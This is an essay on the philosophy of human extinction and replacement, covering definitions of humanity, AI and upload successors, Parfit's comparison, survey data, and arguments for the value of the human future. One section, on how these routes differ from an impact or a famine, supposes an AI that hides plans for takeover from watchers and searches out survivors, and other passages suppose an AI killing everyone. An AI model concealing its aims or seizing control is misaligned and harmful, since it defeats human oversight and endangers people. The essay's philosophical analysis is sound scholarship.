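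The three lawyers based their case on human rights, which they traced to membership of a single species. If there were two kinds of human, one might deny the other's rights, and the draft treaty warns that this could easily lead to genocide or slavery. They also argued that only a body representing the whole world had the right to decide the future of the species, not individual scientists or companies. Until such a body decided, a ban would require anyone who wanted to alter embryos to show that it was safe. Annas and colleagues accepted that cloning could save humanity if a disaster left everyone sterile, but they saw no sign of such a need.

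Governments did not adopt the proposed treaty, nor could they agree on a narrower one, proposed by France and Germany, to ban human cloning. In November 2003, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to suspend discussion of the narrower treaty for two years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). Some restrictions already existed. *Heritable human genome editing* describes a traditional view that international human rights law prohibits reproductive cloning and heritable genetic changes, and cites the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty of 1997. Despite such restrictions, a scientist in China announced in 2018 the birth of the first children from gene-edited embryos.

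One objection to the treaty is that most heritable changes would fall far short of creating a new species. For example, doctors might one day repair the faulty gene that causes spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. A child with the repaired gene would have the same version as most other people and could have children with them. A clone would be even less like a new species, since it would copy an existing human's genes. The treaty would ban both kinds of pregnancy to prevent a much larger change that might never follow.

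A new species would require many large changes and a long period in which the altered and unaltered groups rarely had children together. People have moved and intermarried throughout history, and modern travel makes this easier. If this continued, altered genes would spread through the population instead of dividing it. Designers could speed up the split by making the groups unable to interbreed, but parents would have little reason to want that for their children. Discrimination or violence between the groups could begin much earlier, so the lawyers' concern about human rights applies whether or not a separate species ever appears.

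### How these routes differ from an impact or a famine

An AI that wanted to take control might hide its plans from anyone watching for them, whereas an asteroid has no aims and does not react to being watched. Aims can also help humans, because people can bargain with an agent, threaten it, or try to give it better goals in the first place. The gradual and genetic routes do not require an agent that wants to replace humanity. Replacement can result from many people, companies and governments each pursuing something else.

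An agent could also act against survivors. In a famine, a remote fishing village may survive because it is remote. RAND's researchers thought isolated communities would be the main obstacle to extinction by disease, but an AI could in principle look for those communities and try again. Estimates of how many people could survive an impact winter are therefore a poor guide to how many could survive a deliberate attempt to find and kill them. A takeover or violent competition could involve such a search, but replacement by altered descendants or uploads need not, because they might have no wish to harm anyone.

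People would also have to build these successors, or become them, on purpose. Companies and governments could decide not to build a dangerous AI, whereas asteroids exist regardless of human choices. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are also made deliberately, but their makers do not usually intend them to run the economy. Deciding not to build a dangerous AI may be difficult in practice, because the same systems could cure diseases, earn profits and win wars. Vermeer's team opposed halting AI development for that reason and preferred measures that would help against several dangers, such as fewer nuclear weapons and better surveillance for pandemics.

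There is also no record of successors like the one for asteroid impacts, because no species on Earth has ever built its own replacement. Estimates of the danger therefore have to come from arguments about how successors would behave, and small changes in those arguments can lead to very different numbers. The lack of a record does not mean that the danger is large.

The dust from an asteroid impact would eventually settle, and surviving plants and animals could spread again without interference. But successors might go on using land, energy and minerals for millions of years. They could restore or clear forests, and help or prevent the evolution of another intelligent species. Long after the last human died, they might still be able to explain why humans had gone extinct.

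## Whether replacement counts as human extinction

An AI that killed every human and went on running the planet would end *Homo sapiens*. Whether it would also end humanity depends on what "humanity" means. Several of the best-known writers on existential risk use the word for a class of beings that could outlive the species, and under at least one of their definitions that class would include the AI.

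### Definitions of humanity

The narrowest definition of "human" in common use is the biological one in the EA Forum entry on human extinction, which covers only *Homo sapiens*. Scientists also use "human" for the whole genus *Homo*, which includes Neanderthals. Every other species in the genus has died out, so both definitions currently cover the same living people. They would no longer do so if *Homo sapiens* gave rise to a new species of *Homo*.

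Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" covers any intelligent life that originated on Earth, regardless of ancestry, body or feelings. Taken literally, it would include an intelligent species that evolved from raccoons long after the last person died.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use a narrower definition in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which argues that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's decisions. They count as human both *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, meaning that the descendants' interests matter morally for their own sake about as much as ours do. The descendants may belong to another species and need not be biological. This definition excludes the raccoons' heirs, because they would not descend from us, and any machine with no interests of its own.

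Ord begins with humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. If people somehow gave rise to new kinds of moral agents, he would include them in "humanity" too, according to passages that Finneron-Burns quotes in *‘Humanity’*. A moral agent can weigh reasons about right and wrong and act on them. A newborn baby cannot yet do this but still has moral status. A machine that could suffer but not deliberate might satisfy Greaves and MacAskill's criterion but not Ord's, while one that deliberated well but felt nothing might satisfy only Ord's.

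LessWrong's *Existential risk*, a reference page on a discussion site, quotes another version from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom founded in 2005. The institute said that by "humanity" it did not mean the biological species. If people merged with intelligent machines or replaced themselves with them, this would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, although it might be if the new beings had a far worse quality of life. Successors with miserable lives could therefore count as humanity in the institute's sense even if their existence were a catastrophe.

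These differences are easy to miss because writers often use a broad and a narrow sense of "human" side by side. ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews the extinction of "the human species" but defines existential risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life. The EA Forum entry defines human extinction as the end of the species, then lists it as one of Ord's three types of existential catastrophe. If "human" had the same sense in both statements, the peaceful replacement of *Homo sapiens* by flourishing descendants would be an existential catastrophe, and Ord does not think it would be. The essay in Letras Libres (2026), a Spanish-language magazine, describes people who plan for a posthuman future yet deny that they foresee the end of humanity. They can say this because they count posthumans as part of humanity, though not of our species.

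### How an AI could kill everyone without causing human extinction

Torres points out that, under a broad definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear entirely and forever without human extinction having occurred. The reasoning has three premises when applied to Bostrom's definition and a hostile AI.

1. Anything that is Earth-originating intelligent life is an instance of humanity.
2. Humanity has gone extinct only if instances of it once existed and none remains.
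3. The AI that killed everyone is Earth-originating intelligent life, and it still exists.

It follows that humanity has not gone extinct. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up a premise.

People who use the species definition reject the first premise because they see the AI as something humans made, no more an instance of humanity than a bridge is. Greaves and MacAskill would also reject it, but would replace it with the weaker premise that the AI is an instance of humanity if it is a descendant with comparable moral status. If the AI felt nothing and had no interests, they could then say that humanity had gone extinct. If it had comparable moral status, they would have to accept that humanity had survived, or deny that the AI was a descendant.

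Bostrom could accept the conclusion and still call the takeover an existential catastrophe, because it would be a flawed realisation. He could also reject the third premise by denying that a machine is alive, but then even the best machine civilisation would count as human extinction.

Another option is to give up the second premise and say that extinction can occur even though something survives, if the survivor lacks what mattered. Torres's concept of normative extinction works this way.

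The conclusion sounds absurd partly because "human extinction" normally brings to mind billions of deaths, and eight billion people would still be dead whatever the event was called. The dispute over the definition is only about whether humanity itself was also lost.

### Torres's six senses of extinction

In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres mentions counting at least six types of extinction in the book *Human Extinction* (2024). Three matter less for the question of replacement. Demographic extinction occurs when the population falls to zero, even if humans could later reappear, for example if machines grew them from stored embryos. Phyletic extinction occurs when the species evolves into another one. Premature extinction occurs when humanity ends before achieving something it ought to have achieved, such as a complete science or technological maturity.

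Terminal extinction is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, with or without successors. The term is unrelated to Bostrom's terminal risks. Final extinction is terminal extinction without successors. The asteroid scenario is therefore both terminal and final, while the machine scenario is only terminal.

Normative extinction requires successors, so it cannot happen together with final extinction. Torres illustrates it with an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI kills people for the atoms in their bodies and keeps making paperclips. This is not final extinction, because the AI is a successor, but it is normative extinction for anyone who thinks that successors ought to do or feel something worthwhile.

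The missing attribute does not have to be visible. In another of Torres's examples, the world looks exactly like ours, but its people are philosophical zombies, meaning that they have no conscious experience. Someone who believes that nothing has value without consciousness would consider this world no better than final extinction.

Unlike the other two kinds, normative extinction depends on what one thinks is valuable about humanity. Two people who agreed on every fact about a successor could still disagree about whether it had occurred, if one thought that only consciousness mattered and the other also required love or a sense of beauty. Terminal extinction requires no such judgement, although it may be hard to say exactly when a gradually changing species has ended.

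Torres argues that many transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond human limits, care about final and normative extinction but not about terminal extinction. Their writings partly support this claim. Ord wrote that preserving humanity as it is forever might squander its legacy, and Bostrom wrote that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. These remarks imply that the survival of an unchanged species is not enough, but not that its members' deaths are unimportant or that *Homo sapiens* would have to disappear. A world in which some people changed and others stayed as they were would also avoid the loss Bostrom described.

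### Finneron-Burns on what humanity is made of

Finneron-Burns separates the question of what humanity is from the question of what makes it valuable. The two are easy to confuse because people who value humans for their intelligence tend to include intelligence in their definition of humanity. She tests the species definition with cases in which *Homo sapiens* survives but many people would feel that humanity had not.

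In one case, a catastrophe leaves perhaps a single man and woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, so people keep their human bodies but lose complex language, art and science. In a third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a brutal world government. She also discusses an example by the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from nothing, without knowing that any earlier one existed. Frick thought the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost.

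Such cases suggest defining humanity by capacities such as reasoning, creating culture and flourishing, but under that definition humanity could continue without any humans. Finneron-Burns imagines uploads or conscious machines that make discoveries, have emotions and never catch a disease. They might live longer than people and have more time for games. If only these capacities mattered, nothing important would end when the last human died. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why it matters that the capacities belong to human bodies.

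Her own explanation draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Whether humans or robots write symphonies may not matter from the universe's point of view, but it can matter to humans, who feel kinship with their own kind. Finneron-Burns therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She concludes that replacement by machines would end humanity even if the machines could do everything that humans can. On her account, intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction.

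This explains why someone might mourn humanity without thinking humans superior to all possible machines. In making a different point, she says humanity is less like the Great Sphinx, which people can preserve without making another, than like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old. One could add that a forest can survive while beeches gradually replace its oaks, but someone who loved the oaks would still have lost something real.

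Her definition has the awkward consequence that humanity is extinct in the wretched world while billions of people are alive, because it makes flourishing part of what humanity is. If a revolution freed them a century later, humanity would come back from extinction even though people had been alive the whole time. It seems simpler to say that humanity existed throughout but lost most of what made its existence worthwhile. The case of the virus is harder, because reason is more plausibly part of what makes a being human than happiness is, but even there most people would probably call the victims human and want doctors to treat them.

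### Greaves on existential catastrophe

Someone who cannot settle what humanity is might still ask whether a given replacement would be an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), Greaves compares several ways to define the term precisely. One choice is whether to judge an event *ex post*, by how the future turns out, or *ex ante*, by the prospects at the time. An *ex ante* definition could refer to a loss of expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability, or to a loss of potential, which depends on what could still be achieved.

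The loss from a handover to machines depends on whether it is measured by expected value, remaining potential or actual outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that a future run by humans would be worth 100 units, but people irreversibly hand the world to machines that have a 5% chance of being conscious. The future is then worth 500 units if the machines are conscious and nothing if they are not. The expected value falls from 100 to 25. But if potential means the best future still possible, the handover has destroyed none of it, because a future worth 500 units remains possible. Judged by the actual outcome, the handover is a great success if the machines are conscious and a complete loss if they are not.

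The example suggests that potential, understood this way, is too lenient a standard for judging irreversible gambles, because almost any reckless choice leaves some remote chance of a wonderful result. Defining potential as what humanity could bring about with reasonable confidence would avoid this problem, but the definition would then depend on probabilities again.

Greaves also asks what kind of probability an expected-value definition should use. The people making the handover might be certain that the machines were conscious when the evidence supported only a 5% chance. By their estimate, the expected value would rise to 500. If the definition used that estimate, people could avoid causing an existential catastrophe just by being overconfident. Probabilities that fit the available evidence therefore seem better for judging risks.

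Each of these approaches defines the loss in terms of value, so the end of *Homo sapiens* is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. This avoids arguments about the boundaries of the species, but not about the value of whatever comes next. Someone who agrees with Finneron-Burns would assign very little value to even the happiest machines.

### Six cases, from slow evolution to unconscious machines

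The cases below are ordered from most to least like ordinary descent. In all of them the last *Homo sapiens* is gone for good, and the successors are at least as capable as people are now. In the first four, the successors are also conscious and able to reason about morality. The entries apply each definition as its author worded it, and "unclear" means the wording does not settle the case.

| What replaces *Homo sapiens* | Species definition | Bostrom | Greaves and MacAskill | Ord | Finneron-Burns |
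|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new species, by slow natural evolution | Extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct | Unclear |
| A larger related population that absorbs the last humans | Extinct, if the two were separate species | Not extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct | Unclear |
| Descendants enhanced over centuries | Extinct, once they are a new species | Not extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct | Unclear |
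| Uploads | Extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct, if uploads are descendants | Not extinct | Extinct |
| Conscious AI raised on human culture | Extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct, if it is a descendant of comparable moral status | Not extinct, if it is a moral agent | Extinct |
| Capable AI with no consciousness | Extinct | Not extinct, if it is life | Extinct, if moral status requires consciousness | Depends on whether it can be a moral agent | Extinct |

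All six are terminal but not final extinctions in Torres's sense. For someone whose one requirement for successors is consciousness, only the last is a normative extinction.

Slow evolution resembles pseudoextinction in the fossil record, and National Academies' *Species Extinctions* likewise distinguishes "dead-end" extinction, without replacement, from extinction with replacement. No generation need suffer or even notice the change. Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in it, and she suggests that a later species of *Homo* would probably have greater abilities than ours. Greater abilities are doubtful, because natural selection favours traits that leave more offspring, and intelligence need not be one of them. If reason slowly faded, the result would resemble her virus case spread over many thousands of years. Under Bostrom's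 definition, humanity would then end even though its descendants survived.

Neanderthals disappeared as a distinct population about 40,000 years ago, after some of them had children with *Homo sapiens*. Most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa inherited roughly 1% to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, about the share expected from a single great-great-great-great-grandparent. Biologists normally call the Neanderthals extinct, but some have classified them as a subspecies of *Homo sapiens*. Under that classification, the species survived the loss of its Neanderthal population.

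A Neanderthal philosopher might have defined "Neanderthalkind" as Neanderthals and any descendants of comparable moral status. By that definition, Neanderthalkind now has billions of members, because billions of people have some Neanderthal ancestry. Yet no one alive has a Neanderthal's body, and whatever languages or stories Neanderthals had are gone. The philosopher might reasonably have wanted more to survive. The same could happen to unaltered humans if a much larger altered population absorbed them, so a definition of humanity based on descent may need to require more continuity than a trace of ancestry.

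**Enhancement.** Suppose parents make small genetic changes to their children for twenty generations, or about 500 years. Each generation could have children with the one before, but the twentieth could not have had them with the first. No child belongs to a different species from their parents, so nobody could name the day on which *Homo sapiens* ended. The resulting species might be identical to one that evolution would have produced much more slowly. Both processes end the species, so anyone who accepts the slow one but objects to this one must be objecting to its speed or to the deliberate choice.

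If uploading preserves a person, as Bostrom supposes, everyone alive could survive the extinction of *Homo sapiens* by uploading. If an upload is only a copy, the people who uploaded would all have died. Both cases count the same under the definitions in the table, because none of those definitions depends on whether the same individuals continue to exist. People deciding whether to upload would probably care most about whether they would survive it.

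It is uncertain whether an AI trained on human books and conversation would count as a descendant of humanity. An adopted child can carry on a family without a genetic link, which is some reason to count cultural inheritance. But an AI could learn everything it knows from human culture and still kill humans. If it were conscious, reasoned about morality and counted as a descendant, humanity would have survived according to Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill, and Ord. This would be true even if the AI had killed everyone, because their definitions depend only on who exists afterwards. Distinguishing a peaceful succession from a massacre also requires looking at the process of Going Extinct.

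The broad definitions disagree about AI without consciousness. Bostrom's definition covers intelligent machines if they count as life, while Greaves and MacAskill would normally deny moral status to beings for whom nothing can go well or badly. Ord's wording is open to dispute, because a machine might sort good moral arguments from bad ones and act on the results, but some philosophers would deny that anything without feelings can really respond to a moral reason.

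### Agreeing to prevent extinction and wanting opposite things

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a 22-word statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Many news reports took "extinction" to mean the death of the human species. Torres observes that the statement did not specify whose extinction, and that some prominent signatories may have had a broader category in mind. A short text that many people can sign naturally leaves such things open, and most signatories would presumably have opposed the death of everyone now alive.

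Two people can support the same measures against extinction without discovering that they disagree about what should survive. One person may want *Homo sapiens* to continue, while another wants intelligent, conscious life from Earth to continue and has no preference about its biology. Both would pay to deflect a large asteroid, and both would try to stop an unconscious AI from killing everyone.

Someone who counts replacement as human extinction and someone who does not would disagree about a treaty banning heritable changes to embryos, or a plan to build conscious machines that would gradually replace biological humans. The first person might regard the plan as deliberate extinction, while the second might regard it as insurance against extinction, since machines could survive disasters that would kill every biological human. If the first person proposed a permanent ban on all such projects,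 the second could object, as Bostrom does, that the ban might be an existential catastrophe.

Torres goes further and calls many people with the second outlook pro-extinctionists, meaning that they think it would be better if humans no longer existed. In Truthdig, Torres claims that they are no less intent on eliminating *Homo sapiens* than the efilists, who want all sentient life to end. This is fair to those who argue that the species should make way for something better, but too strong for those who would merely accept a successor. Being indifferent to whether a species survives is different from wanting it to die out, and a person who would let humans and machines live side by side need not hold either attitude.

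Even so, the two people could both give money to the same organisation because it promised to prevent human extinction. If it used the money to create conscious successors to *Homo sapiens*, the second donor might be delighted, but the first would have helped pay for the outcome they wanted to prevent.

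## Why extinction would be bad beyond the deaths it causes

Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die whether or not humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early, and that the main difference seems to be whether others outlive them. Successors would outlive them too, so we should ask why being outlived by anyone matters.

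Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least insofar as people suffered or died early. Torres sorts views on whether anything else matters into three families. On the equivalence view, nothing else makes extinction bad. On the further-loss view, Being Extinct (the state of no longer existing) is a loss beyond the harm of Going Extinct (the process of dying out). On the pro-extinctionist view, Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most people who hold this view reject killing anyone to bring it about.

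The first two families of views disagree about a thought experiment. Imagine one world with 11 billion people and another with 10 billion. A catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in the first world and none in the second. The two catastrophes are equally bad on the equivalence view, but the second is worse, perhaps far worse, on the further-loss view. Supporters of the further-loss view therefore have to explain what the second world has lost besides those 10 billion lives.

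### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument that extinction would be bad beyond the deaths it causes comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, and Parfit asked whether the greater difference is between the first two or the last two.

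A catastrophe that killed 99% of a population of eight billion would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the remaining 1% would add 80 million. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and 99% dead than between 99% and 100% dead. *Psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, 2018) describes this as a psychological hypothesis that people would focus on the individuals who suffer and die. Parfit himself thought the last 1% made the greater difference, because their deaths would also destroy humanity's entire future.

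His judgement depends on the descendants that the 80 million could have if they survived, for as long as the Earth stayed habitable. He was not claiming that 80 million deaths are worse than 7.92 billion. Someone who thought that so few survivors would never recover might see little difference between the two wars.

### How lay people judge the comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", left the kind of catastrophe open, and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and everyone's death last then said which difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100% dying.

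Some participants saw only this plain version, while others saw one of four variations:

- The catastrophe killed zebras instead of people.
- It left people unable to have children but killed no one.
- The instructions reminded participants that humanity could recover from the deaths of 80% and go on to have a long future, but not from extinction.
- Humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a utopia without war, crime or depression.

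The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | UK public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
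| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's guess was right about the general public. But people still care about extinction despite the low figures. In a separate study of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad, and the average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Schubert and colleagues think that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the long term. The zebra version supports this, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras. The sterilisation version is harder to interpret. Nobody dies in it, yet 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans still thought the difference between sterilising nobody and sterilising 80% was greater than the difference between sterilising 80% and sterilising everyone. Some may have been thinking of the distress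 of billions of people unable to have children. In the American sample, the results for this version were also too close to those for the plain version to rule out chance.

The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries, which suggests that many people had not thought about the distant future until reminded of it. Some may also have taken the reminder as a hint about which answer to give. The large effect of the utopia version suggests that people care about the expected quality of the future as well as its length, though this version also guaranteed that humanity would recover.

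None of the versions mentioned successors. Participants in the utopia version were told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which need not happen in the machine future. The experiments therefore do not show how people would judge succession. They also cannot settle whether Parfit was right, because that depends on the arguments that extinction involves a further loss beyond the deaths.

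### The welfare of future people

One argument for a further loss counts the good lives that extinction would prevent.

1. If humanity survives, very many people will live in the future, and on the whole their lives will be good.
2. Other things being equal, adding good lives makes the world better.
3. Extinction would prevent all of those lives.
4. Extinction would therefore make the world much worse than it could have been, apart from any harm to people now alive.

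The number of future lives could be enormous. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people would live if humanity lasted another 10 million years with a steady population and 100-year lifespans. Bostrom's conservative estimate is 10<sup>16</sup>, twenty times larger. But the first premise also requires the lives to be good. If they were bad, the same reasoning would count in favour of extinction.

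*Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) defends a strict version of this argument, the "welfare aggregation view", which holds that the value of humanity's future is simply the total goodness of the lives in it. Fanciullo imagines a future in which people keep being born forever, but every life is miserable and none can improve. Extinction seems better than such a future, as the view implies.

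Many philosophers reject the second premise. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) cites what the philosopher John Broome calls the "intuition of neutrality", the idea that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. A couple who decide against having a child do not seem to have made the world worse, even if the child would have been happy, because no one exists who has missed out. If one absent child is no loss, it is hard to see why 500 trillion would be. The American participants in Schubert and colleagues' separate study were also lukewarm about the premise. Asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, they answered 4.45 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7.

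Broome has shown that neutrality is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose a couple could have a child with a welfare of 5 or, by waiting for a medical treatment, the same child with a welfare of 8. If "neutral" means "exactly as good as having no child", then the two births must be equally good, since each is exactly as good as having no child. But the later birth is better, because it is better for the child and worse for no one.

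A defender of neutrality can say that having the child is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as not having it. That avoids the contradiction but creates another problem. Suppose the couple already have a daughter with a welfare of 10, and the treatment would reduce it to 9.

| Choice | Daughter's welfare | New child's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No new child | 10 | none |
| Child without treatment | 10 | 5 |
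| Child with treatment | 9 | 8 |

Treatment seems better than no treatment, because the child gains 3 and the daughter loses only 1. If adding a person is neutral, having the child without treatment is not worse than having no child. So having the child with treatment cannot be worse than having no child either, even though it harms the daughter and the only other change, adding the child, is supposedly neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out a real harm.

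The example makes neutrality less attractive but does not prove that happy lives improve the world. Someone might accept greediness as the lesser evil, or deny that outcomes with different people always fit into one consistent ranking. Knutzen's middle position is that existence may benefit a happy person, and that this may be at least a weak reason to create them. With trillions of possible people, weak reasons might add up to a strong one.

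The argument would apply equally to future people who were not human. Uploads or conscious machines with good lives would add welfare to the world as humans would, and might add more if they were happier or more numerous. Fanciullo allows for this by treating extinction as the end of humanity and of any posthumans close enough to it. If lost welfare is the only thing that would make Being Extinct bad, flourishing successors could make up for all of the further loss, but machines that felt nothing would not make up for any of it, however many there were.

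### The value of humanity itself

Frick gives a reason to prevent extinction that is compatible with neutrality about creating happy lives. It relies on final value, the value something has for its own sake.

1. Humanity has final value, as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures do.
2. Responding properly to something with final value includes being disposed to ensure that it survives.
3. Extinction would end humanity.
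4. People therefore have a reason to prevent extinction, even if no one would be worse off afterwards.

People who value blue whales in this way want the species to continue, but not necessarily as many whales as possible. Similarly, someone could hope that humanity survives without thinking that 20 billion people would be better than 10 billion. Frick adds that the reason is for keeping humanity flourishing, not merely in existence, and that it would presumably no longer apply if future lives were not worth living.

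Fanciullo objects that no one can say how much this extra value is worth. He imagines a series of futures, the first of which contains only lives barely worth living. In each later future, one more life falls just below that line, until every life is barely not worth living. Frick would presumably say that the first future is better than extinction and the last is worse, so his answer has to change somewhere in between.

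If humanity has value of its own, beyond the value of the lives in it, it is hard to say how much. Suppose the future contains a thousand lives, each worth +1 or −1. If half are good and half bad, they total 0, and turning one good life into a bad one lowers the total to −2. If humanity's own value is 1, this second future is worth −1 overall, which is already worse than extinction at 0. Humanity's value then makes a difference only when the good and bad lives balance exactly, which hardly fits the idea that humanity is precious. If its value is 200, survival is better than extinction until 600 of the lives are bad, but there seems to be no principled reason to choose 200 over 20 or 400.

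One reply is that survival and extinction might be only roughly comparable over part of the series. Fanciullo illustrates this with Parfit's question of whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Perhaps neither was greater, but they were not exactly equal either, since one more good paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater genius. Likewise, a slightly unhappy future might be neither better nor worse than extinction. Fanciullo answers that there must still be a point in the series where futures stop being roughly comparable to extinction and become worse than it, and that no one can justify where that point falls.

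Fanciullo accepts that this does not refute Frick's view, since humanity might have a definite value that no one knows how to measure. The objection also applies widely. Few people could say exactly how many hospital beds a medieval cathedral is worth, but that is weak evidence that the cathedral has no value apart from its visitors' enjoyment. Even the welfare view needs exact exchange rates, for example between an hour of pain and an hour of pleasure, to decide which lives fall just below the line. The series makes a good case against precise claims about humanity's value, but a much weaker case that humanity has none.

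Suppose machines that were happier, wiser and kinder than humans replaced humanity. If humanity itself has final value, that value would be lost even if the machines had great final value of their own, much as a great painting is lost if its owner burns it and hangs a better one in its place. Mogensen describes views of this kind as "conservative valuing", because on these views people should conserve valuable things that already exist.

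This assumes that "humanity" means human beings. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns says the word sometimes seems to refer to something like a corporate body, independent of the individuals in it. A company can outlast all its original staff, so perhaps humanity could survive if altered descendants or even uploads gradually replaced its original members. This is easier to accept for a slow change from within than for a takeover by machines that humans built.

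### What present-day values need from the future

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Scheffler thinks most people would still be deeply shaken, and that many activities would seem less worthwhile. A scientist might see little point in starting work on a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to develop.

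Scheffler also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. No one in that world dies early, including the last people born, so no one's children or grandchildren are in danger. He expects that many people would still despair or become emotionally detached from things they used to care about.

Scheffler argues from such cases that much of what people value depends on others coming after them. Some activities, such as cancer research, aim at benefits that only later generations will receive. Others, such as teaching a musical tradition, are part of something people expect to continue. Scheffler also thinks that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last, so people who love singing, friendship or family celebrations have a reason to regret a world in which these have ended.

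Someone who holds the equivalence view could accept almost everything in these cases. People would feel the despair before the last of them died, so it is part of Going Extinct. An asteroid that struck without warning would cause no such despair. Torres uses this point to argue that dying out could involve extra suffering, because no one could take comfort in the thought that life would go on.

Scheffler would reply that the despair is a reaction to a loss, not the loss itself. Parents who learned that their daughter would die soon after them would be distressed, but their distress would not be the main reason her death was bad. It would show that they cared about her and not only about their own peace of mind. Similarly, the reactions Scheffler describes suggest that people care whether humanity continues after them. This makes it plausible that they value the human future for its own sake,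 but it does not prove that the future has value apart from their attachment to it.

The argument may also not apply to extinction in the far future. Humanity will end one day, and most people can accept this if the end is remote enough. The philosopher Handfield argues that the strongest reasons to prolong the species will come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. He calls these reasons "partial" because they depend on who people are and what they care about, like a parent's reasons to favour their own child. On his account, impartial reasons may eventually favour ending the species, so its last members could face a tragic choice.

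Successors could preserve some of what people now care about. Machines could use a mathematician's theorems as well as humans could, but they would have less use for a cure for cancer. A composer might be glad that conscious machines would listen to her music, but a violin teacher who hoped that children would keep learning to play might not be. People who wanted grandchildren would probably take little comfort from a flourishing population of machines, unless they regarded the machines as family.

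Knutzen notes that Scheffler's account favours preservation over change, because people are attached to a form of life with a particular culture and history. Successors who kept human languages, stories and customs would therefore make up for more of the loss than successors who had abandoned them, even if both were equally happy. Uploads might make up for the most at first, since they would begin with human memories and attachments. But after a million years of improving themselves, they might have almost no interest in human customs.

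### Unfinished projects

Scheffler gives most weight to keeping valuable things going. Knutzen develops a different idea, which comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, partly because some of its long-term endeavours are unfinished.

1. Humanity has begun some valuable projects that have a goal but that no single generation can complete.
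2. Completing such a project, or getting closer to completing it, has a value that does not depend only on making people better off.
3. If humanity died out soon, those projects would stop.
4. Early extinction would therefore be bad in a way that counting lives leaves out.

Knutzen's main example is science, whose goal is to understand nature systematically. He compares it to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they will never see. He assumes that art, by contrast, has no final goal, so it can be worth continuing but not completing. Parfit had described people with a similar concern, who care most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, and who think the highest achievements of all three lie in the future.

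Some important goals give no reason to keep humanity in existence. Ending hunger may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but hunger would also end if humanity went extinct. Knutzen thinks that finding out whether intelligent life exists elsewhere could be a reason for humanity to continue, whereas the duty to feed everyone applies only as long as there are people.

He tests the second premise by holding welfare constant. Even if future people would be equally well off without a unified theory of physics, it seems worth hoping that they find one. He also imagines a choice between a longer future with little cultural progress and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so the longer future contains more total welfare. Someone might still reasonably prefer the shorter one, which would make no sense if progress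 mattered only as a source of welfare.

The objection Knutzen takes most seriously compares progress to a chain of lights. Suppose people all over the world held up lights that formed a beautiful pattern when seen from space, but nobody ever saw it or got anything out of taking part. This would be pointless. Progress that made nobody's life better might be just as pointless, however impressive it looked over the whole of history.

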